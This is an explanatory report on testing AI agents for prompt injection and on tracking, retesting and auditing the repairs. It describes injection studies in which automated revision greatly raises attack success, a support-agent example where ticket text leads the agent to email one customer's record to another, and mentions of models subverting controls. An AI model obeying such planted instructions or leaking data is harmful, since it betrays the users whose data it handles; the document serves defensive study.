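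Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive supplied two to three billion pages a month, but that the search concentrated on sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media. The search also couldn't cover private email, which EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used. And because a search for known patterns finds mainly unoriginal attacks, it may have missed the skilled attackers.

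Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, provide the best link between real attacks and laboratory tests. They collected web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept 32,187 that contained real injections. They then tried a sample of 1,024 cases, most of them based on these real injections, on seven models. Sent unchanged, the injections succeeded between 0.49% and 4% of the time. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each one, with up to 64 attempts:

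| Target | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

Most of the attacks that people had planted on websites were weak, but a program could quickly turn many of them into strong ones. A company that tests only with attacks already seen in the field therefore doesn't learn how its system would handle attackers who improve their methods.

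The study also found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked in a separate test. A test that asks a model to identify attacks therefore can't replace one that gives it a task to carry out.

### Why this record gives no detection rate

It would be useful to know what share of exploitable vulnerabilities testers find before attackers do:

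$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{exploitable flaws that testers found first}}{\text{all exploitable flaws}}$$

We can't tell from the public record what share of flaws researchers find before attackers use them, because some flaws and attacks go unreported. Suppose researchers report 40 flaws in a year with no known abuse, and companies discover another 10 because attackers used them. Researchers seem to have found 40 of the 50 flaws first, or 80%. But if there were 50 more flaws that nobody had reported, the share would be only 40%. If attackers had also secretly used 15 of the 40 before researchers found them, it would be 25%.

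The record is incomplete in other ways. Companies often fix flaws that their own testers find without announcing them, so testing looks less effective than it is. Victims may never notice some attacks, and the absence of those attacks from the record makes testing look more effective. Once a company has repaired a flaw, nobody can find out whether an attacker would have discovered it, and some of the flaws that researchers report might have stayed unused for years.

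Even the *BrowseSafe++* collection has this problem. It includes only pages that a detector or a list of suspicious phrases flagged, so it omits any injection that got past both.

A company can plant known flaws in a test copy of its own system and count how many the testers find. If they find 8 of 10, the detection rate is 80%, but only for the kinds of flaws the company thought to plant.

It can also have two teams work separately and compare their findings. If the first finds $n_1$ flaws, the second finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, a standard estimate of the total is

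$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 4 probably remain. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that one team's findings don't depend on the other's. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

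### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing can lead to a complete defence. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of rules of a certain kind can prove every true statement of mathematics. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies a later version of this result, by Gregory Chaitin, to the guardrails around AI systems. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June.

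The argument uses these definitions:

- $\Pi$ is a policy that determines which prompts a system should block.
- $\Gamma_\Pi$ is the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks.
- $T_\Pi$ is a true statement about something the policy deems unacceptable.
- $C_\Pi(T_\Pi, p)$ is a checker, which returns 1 only if $p$ is a valid proof of $T_\Pi$. Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers.

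The main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement it can never verify:

$$\text{for every } C_\Pi \text{ there is a } T_\Pi \text{ such that } C_\Pi(T_\Pi, p) \neq 1 \text{ for all } p$$

The statement in the proof concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but for a million random letters there is usually no program much shorter than the text itself. The proof goes as follows:

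1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number $n$, and for a prompt $x$ consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
3. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
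4. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Most of this program stays the same whatever $n$ is. Writing down $n$ itself takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
5. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program shorter than $n$ bits would have output it, and the statement it had just verified would be false. So the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

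Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST likewise presents the result as proof that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. A guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it, and every prompt in the proof comes from $\Gamma_\Pi$, which by definition contains prompts that the policy blocks. A rule that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample, because it is finite and nothing gets past it, although it would make the system useless. Vassilev's conclusion would require a proof that any guardrail that lets useful requests through must also let some harmful ones through.

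A second theorem covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. It has a further difficulty because the search program in step 4 must contain the checker. A model that reads a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can take a prompt of about 4 MB. A checker the size of the filter Chen and colleagues trained, which has 800 million parameters, would take up about 1.6 GB at two bytes per parameter. The search program would then be far longer than any possible prompt, so the contradiction in step 5 would not arise. For $n$ large enough to produce that contradiction, the statement about program length would be false for every prompt, and the checker would fail to verify it for that reason alone.

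Vassilev's practical advice may still be right. Attackers in the experiments broke every defence or model they attacked hard enough, which supports continuous testing more strongly than the proof does.

### What remains open even if the conclusion is true

Even if every useful guardrail has a prompt that defeats it, an attacker still has to find that prompt. Vassilev points out that the proof gives no method for finding it, and that new rules may stop prompts that worked against the old ones. In the announcement, NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Whether that is achievable depends on how quickly the required resources grow with each repair, which a proof that such prompts exist can't show.

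The proof also leaves open what happens after a prompt succeeds. Vassilev's list of guardrails includes software that restricts an agent's tools, but the proof does not depend on how that software works. For example, even if a prompt takes over the support agent's model, the database will refuse to return another customer's record. A programming error could still make this control fail, but developers can find and fix ordinary faults of that kind.

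Permissions can't contain every kind of harm, because even an agent with no tools could give a customer false information. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when they only tried to change its answer to the user, and 8% of the time when they tried to make it change stored data or take some other action.

### The case for testing anyway

Testing could be worthwhile even if it never finds every flaw, because it may remove the easy attacks and make the others harder. The evidence that it removes easy attacks is fairly good. In *SIR*, the fixed attack's success rate fell from 16% on Opus 4.6 to 4% on Opus 4.8. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising them had almost stopped working, and that most of the remaining successes came from attackers that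 adapted. OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time.

The searches of the public web also found mostly low-effort attacks. If many attackers copy a known injection and move on when it fails, blocking known injections prevents real harm. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

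There is less evidence about how much effort the remaining attacks take. Kurakin and colleagues tested several generations of Gemini with the same scenarios and the same attacker. Within 150 attempts, the strongest attacker broke 97% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 69% on 3.7 Flash, 66% on 3.8 Flash and 13% on Gemini 4 Argon. Breaking Argon takes more attempts and a better attacking model. The best downloadable model they tried as an attacker broke only about 3% of scenarios on Argon.

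Some of this improvement may have come from changes unrelated to security tests, since Argon is also a more capable model. But developers do use test results to train their models. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and with its newest automated attackers, and reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The extra cost may not last. When Argon was released, few attackers had a model as good. Once they do, the 13% figure will be more relevant than the 3% one, even with the same defence. A company that tested its agent against the best attacker available a year ago should therefore test again, even if the agent hasn't changed.

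Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts all failed. He accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

None of these studies compares break-ins at companies that test their agents with break-ins at similar companies that don't. That comparison would be difficult, because companies that test more may also have better staff and notice more attacks. So the evidence that testing prevents harm is indirect. It consists of flaws that companies fixed before any known abuse and attacks that no longer work.

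## Repairing, retesting and proving the work to outsiders

Even when testers find a flaw first, attackers can exploit it until someone repairs it. Organisations therefore track each finding until they have fixed the flaw or accepted the risk in writing.

### From finding to closure

Each finding needs one owner, a named person with the authority and budget to get it fixed. The support agent's leak involves the application's developers, the database administrator and the staff who answer tickets, and without an owner each group can wait for the others. The head of customer support, who already decides which remaining risks to accept, is a sensible choice.

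The deadline should depend on the severity and on what the temporary measure leaves exposed. The developers can reasonably have a few weeks if the company switches off the record tool on the first day, but they should have only days if it just adds a filter. The temporary measure also needs an end date, because otherwise someone may switch the tool back on when the ticket queue gets too long.

Someone other than the person who made the repair should retest it. A developer who misunderstood the flaw will probably misunderstand it again when testing the repair. In a small company, a colleague who wrote none of the new code could do the retest, preferably one who doesn't report to the manager waiting for the release.

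The retester has to switch off the temporary measure in the test copy, because while the record tool is disabled, every attack on it fails whether or not the repair works. The retester should also read the new code and look for a way around it, as an attacker would. If the repair passes, someone still has to confirm that the live system runs the repaired release with the same settings as the test copy.

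The team then searches for the same cause elsewhere. At the support company, the team looks for other required checks that nobody built and other tools that let the model choose whose data to fetch.

The team closes a finding when the retest passes or the owner signs a risk acceptance with an end date. It can also close a finding as a duplicate or a mistake, but it should record the reason, because these labels make it easy to avoid difficult work.

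### The support agent's entry

The company's entry in its plan of action and milestones might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding 31 | Text in a ticket can make the agent email one customer's record to someone else |
| Severity | 8.7 (high), CVSS 4.0 |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Reported | 12 January, release 4.2 |
| Temporary measure | Record tool off since 12 January, and staff look up orders. Ends when the retest passes |
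| Resources | 25 days of developer time and three days of testing |
| Milestones | 23 January: sender check. 30 January: new limits in the record tool, database and email tool. 6 February: fewer record fields and removal of links |
| Same cause elsewhere | The tool that reads tickets accepts any ticket number from the model. Finding 32, repaired in the same release |
| First retest, 9 February | Failed. The tester confirmed one email address, then changed the address on the ticket. The application fetched the second customer's record and sent it to the first address |
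| Second retest, 12 February | Passed. All control tests passed. In 300 whole-path trials, the model tried to follow hidden instructions 81 times, and no forbidden event occurred |
| Remaining risk | Staff with edit rights could plant misleading text. Accepted until 31 March in a separate entry |
| Status | Closed 13 February, release 4.3 |
| Retest or reopen after | A new model, a new tool, a change to how customers identify themselves, a failed nightly test, or a report of leaked data |

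The entry keeps the failed retest because it shows that the tester tried something the developers hadn't considered.

Suppose the provider retires the model in June and the company has to move to its successor. The database rule and the limit on recipients don't depend on the model, but the result of 81 attempts in 300 trials applies only to the old model. The entry should read "retest due" until the company has run the whole suite with the new model.

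The finding reopens if the new model creates another route for the data. For example, the successor might have built-in web search that runs on the provider's servers. The contractor could then plant text in a customer's record that makes the model put the customer's address into a web request. The data would leave without passing through the email tool, so the leak could return even if every existing control still worked.

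### How many reported flaws get fixed

The best public data come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in other people's software with its Claude models. The flaws are in ordinary software, mostly open-source, rather than in AI systems, but the data still show what happens when finding flaws becomes much easier than repairing them.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report to maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

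| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap to different definitions. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, whereas VulnCheck counted only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic hides the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Also, a released patch protects only the users who install it.

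Both percentages may understate how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many reports are recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15. The age of the reports therefore can't fully explain the low percentages.

Checking the reports takes people a long time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's review, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment. Since late October, curl has accepted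 reports of low and medium severity only as public issues.

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. KIberblick points out that this figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside security firms had examined, and that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

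VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws matter little, but the low number could also mean that maintainers fixed the serious flaws in time.

All three have something to sell or promote. Anthropic sells the models, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick's author runs a smaller scanning project that has reported 120 flaws. The author says 80% of them now have fixes and credits this to checking each flaw before reporting it. This is a company's account of its own work, but it fits the curl case, in which poor reports took up the time of the person making the repairs.

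A company that automates its search can create the same problem for its own developers. If the support company's search produces 20 valid findings a month and the developers can repair eight, 144 will be waiting after a year. The company should then spend less on searching and more on repairs, or fix causes that each account for many findings.

### Repairs to AI systems themselves

There is much less evidence about flaws in AI systems. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that customers had fixed 21% of the serious flaws its testers found in generative AI applications, compared with 69% of serious flaws overall. Cobalt benefits if buyers worry about unrepaired flaws, its customers aren't a random sample, and the figures are more than a year old. Still, a gap that large is plausible, because a customer can't patch a rented model and may have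 nobody responsible for the model's behaviour.

Repair times vary widely. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI reported, while Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak. Such cases can't establish a typical repair time, because companies are more willing to publicise quick fixes than slow ones.

Some flaws are never repaired. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine published a report headlined *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A vendor may decline to fix a flaw because it considers the behaviour intended or thinks the user is responsible for preventing the attack. A customer that depends on the product then has to add its own control, stop using the feature or accept the risk in writing.

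### Telling vendors and the public

When a flaw is in someone else's product, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor investigates and fixes it, and they publish the details once users have had a chance to protect themselves. Publishing too early helps attackers, but waiting indefinitely leaves users unaware of a danger they could avoid.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of flaws in its systems within three business days. It asks people who report flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and promises to treat their reports as confidential. Its outbound policy, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, sets no strict date for publication. OpenAI may publish if the vendor agrees or if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. It may also inform government agencies without the vendor's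 consent.

The support company should send its model provider the same details it records in a finding, especially the dated model version and the number of attempts. The two should also agree on when the company may warn its customers. The report may have to go to a different team from the one that handles software flaws. OpenAI has separate channels for AI safety issues, and SecurityBrief describes a public one that covers prompt injection. A finder who isn't sure which channel applies can describe the harm and ask the vendor to forward the report.

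The main public register of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each record has a number and names the affected product and versions, so scanners, vendors and customers can refer to the same flaw. CVE works well for the software around a model, such as a library that runs code hidden in a model file. It can also cover a flaw in a hosted AI product, as with EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

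The CVE format suits weaknesses in a model's behaviour less well. A tendency to follow hidden instructions can't be traced to a single faulty line of code, and it may occur in dozens of products that share a model. Retraining might reduce the attack success rate from 30% to 3%, which leaves no obvious version to list as fixed, and a later update might raise it again. Many such weaknesses therefore have no CVE number, so a scanner that looks only for CVEs won't report them.

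The support company's missing ownership check wouldn't normally get a number either, because nobody else uses the application. If the flaw had exposed real customers' data, the company would need to consider whether the law required it to tell those customers and the data protection authority.

### Measuring the programme

Managers usually want a few figures that show whether the work is getting better. Every useful figure can also improve without any gain in security:

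| Measure | How someone could game it | A check against that |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair: days from the first report to a passed retest | Start the clock late, close findings before the retest, or leave out those still open | Take dates from the original report and list the age of every open finding |
| Reopened findings: share of closed findings whose fault returns within a year | Skip retests, or record a returning fault as a new finding | Compare new findings with old ones by cause |
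| Share found internally: serious flaws that staff or hired testers found before outsiders did | Record many trivial flaws, or make reporting difficult for outsiders | Count only serious flaws, and send a test report through the public channel |
| Age of tests: time since someone last checked that each test can still detect its fault | Change the date or a word in the test | Run the test against a version that has the fault |

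Leaving out open findings can make a company's average repair time look much shorter than it is. Suppose a company repaired eight findings in five days each and has left two harder ones open for 200 days. If it counts only completed repairs, its average is five days, and it can keep that average by never repairing the other two.

The ledger shows another problem, which is that a sudden rise in new reports lowers the share that developers have fixed, even if they work as fast as before. A fairer measure gives every finding the same amount of time:

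$$\text{share fixed within 90 days} = \frac{\text{findings at least 90 days old that took 90 days or less to fix}}{\text{all findings at least 90 days old}}$$

A company can still inflate this by accepting risks instead of fixing them, so it should report the number of acceptances separately. A reopening rate of zero is also suspect, because it may mean either that repairs last or that nobody checks them.

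### What European law and standards require

Customers, insurers and regulators can't rely on internal figures alone, and some have legal powers to ask for more evidence. The EU's AI Act sets different duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout each system's life. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must cover poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

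These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices.

Ordinary customer support isn't on the list, so Article 15 probably won't cover the support agent. It could cover a pump forecasting system if that system were a safety component of a public water supply. The support company has a more immediate duty if the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers its handling of personal data. Article 32 of that law requires, as appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether security measures work.

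Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. Their developers must:

- evaluate the models, including through documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines.

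Developers can use the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to stating which attackers their security should withstand and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it. The full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the support company would see at most a public summary.

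ETSI, a European standards body, offers something closer to a checklist for ordinary companies. Its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, has 13 principles covering a system from design to end of life. It calls for security testing before release and recommends independent testers. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. They should also help customers assess model changes, for instance by giving them early access. A company that follows this advice would retest the support agent when the model changes. The standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

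### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can learn more if they work inside a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

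The first results showed how much the power to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of AI research, not security. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

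Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and test its safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. An evaluator that depends on the company for income has a reason to avoid conclusions that could end the contract.

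In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own training or controls. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

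OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

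These assessments could reveal problems that no outside tester would see. But the work announced so far mostly concerns how models behave and how fast research moves, so the support company won't learn from it whether its provider repaired a particular prompt injection flaw. An embedded assessor could check by choosing closed findings from the provider's records and rerunning the tests.

### Checking that repairs are real

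No agreed method exists for such a check. In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank what AI security needs most. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and their systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for the most demanding red teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. They argue that standards have multiplied but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether anyone follows them. Many attacks on AI have no reliable test, and companies may aim for good audit scores without improving their defences.

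Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test controls, not just read documents. They also propose studying whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies with good assessment results have fewer incidents. For red teaming, they recommend rules for repairs and retests, because companies often have no way to ensure that someone acts on the findings.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and would profit if companies adopted these ideas. They disclose this conflict. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict is still a reason to be careful with the ranking. The argument that protocols are lacking is more credible, because Anthropic concedes much the same about embedded evaluation even though it has reason to present its own arrangements as sound.

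An outsider can still make a modest check with ordinary sampling. Suppose an insurer asks about the support company's 40 closed findings, and the repairs for four of them don't work. If the insurer picks ten at random and watches a tester rerun them, the chance of including at least one bad repair is

$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 0.70$$

With 20 findings the chance rises to about 95%. The insurer has to choose the findings, since the company might otherwise offer its best repairs. The tests also have to be able to detect the faults, so the insurer should ask to see each test fail on the old version.

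The company could also hide a finding by deleting it before the insurer arrives. Anthropic's ledger, described in *About this dashboard* (2026), is a partial solution. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details. Anyone can later hash the published details and compare the result with the original hash to see whether Anthropic changed them after committing to it. The dates are less certain, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

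Every week, the support company could send its insurer a hash of each new finding, adding random text to the record before hashing it so that nobody can guess its contents. If a finding later disappeared or became less severe, the insurer would notice. The hashes wouldn't reveal a finding that the company never recorded, so the insurer should also ask the outside testers how many they reported.
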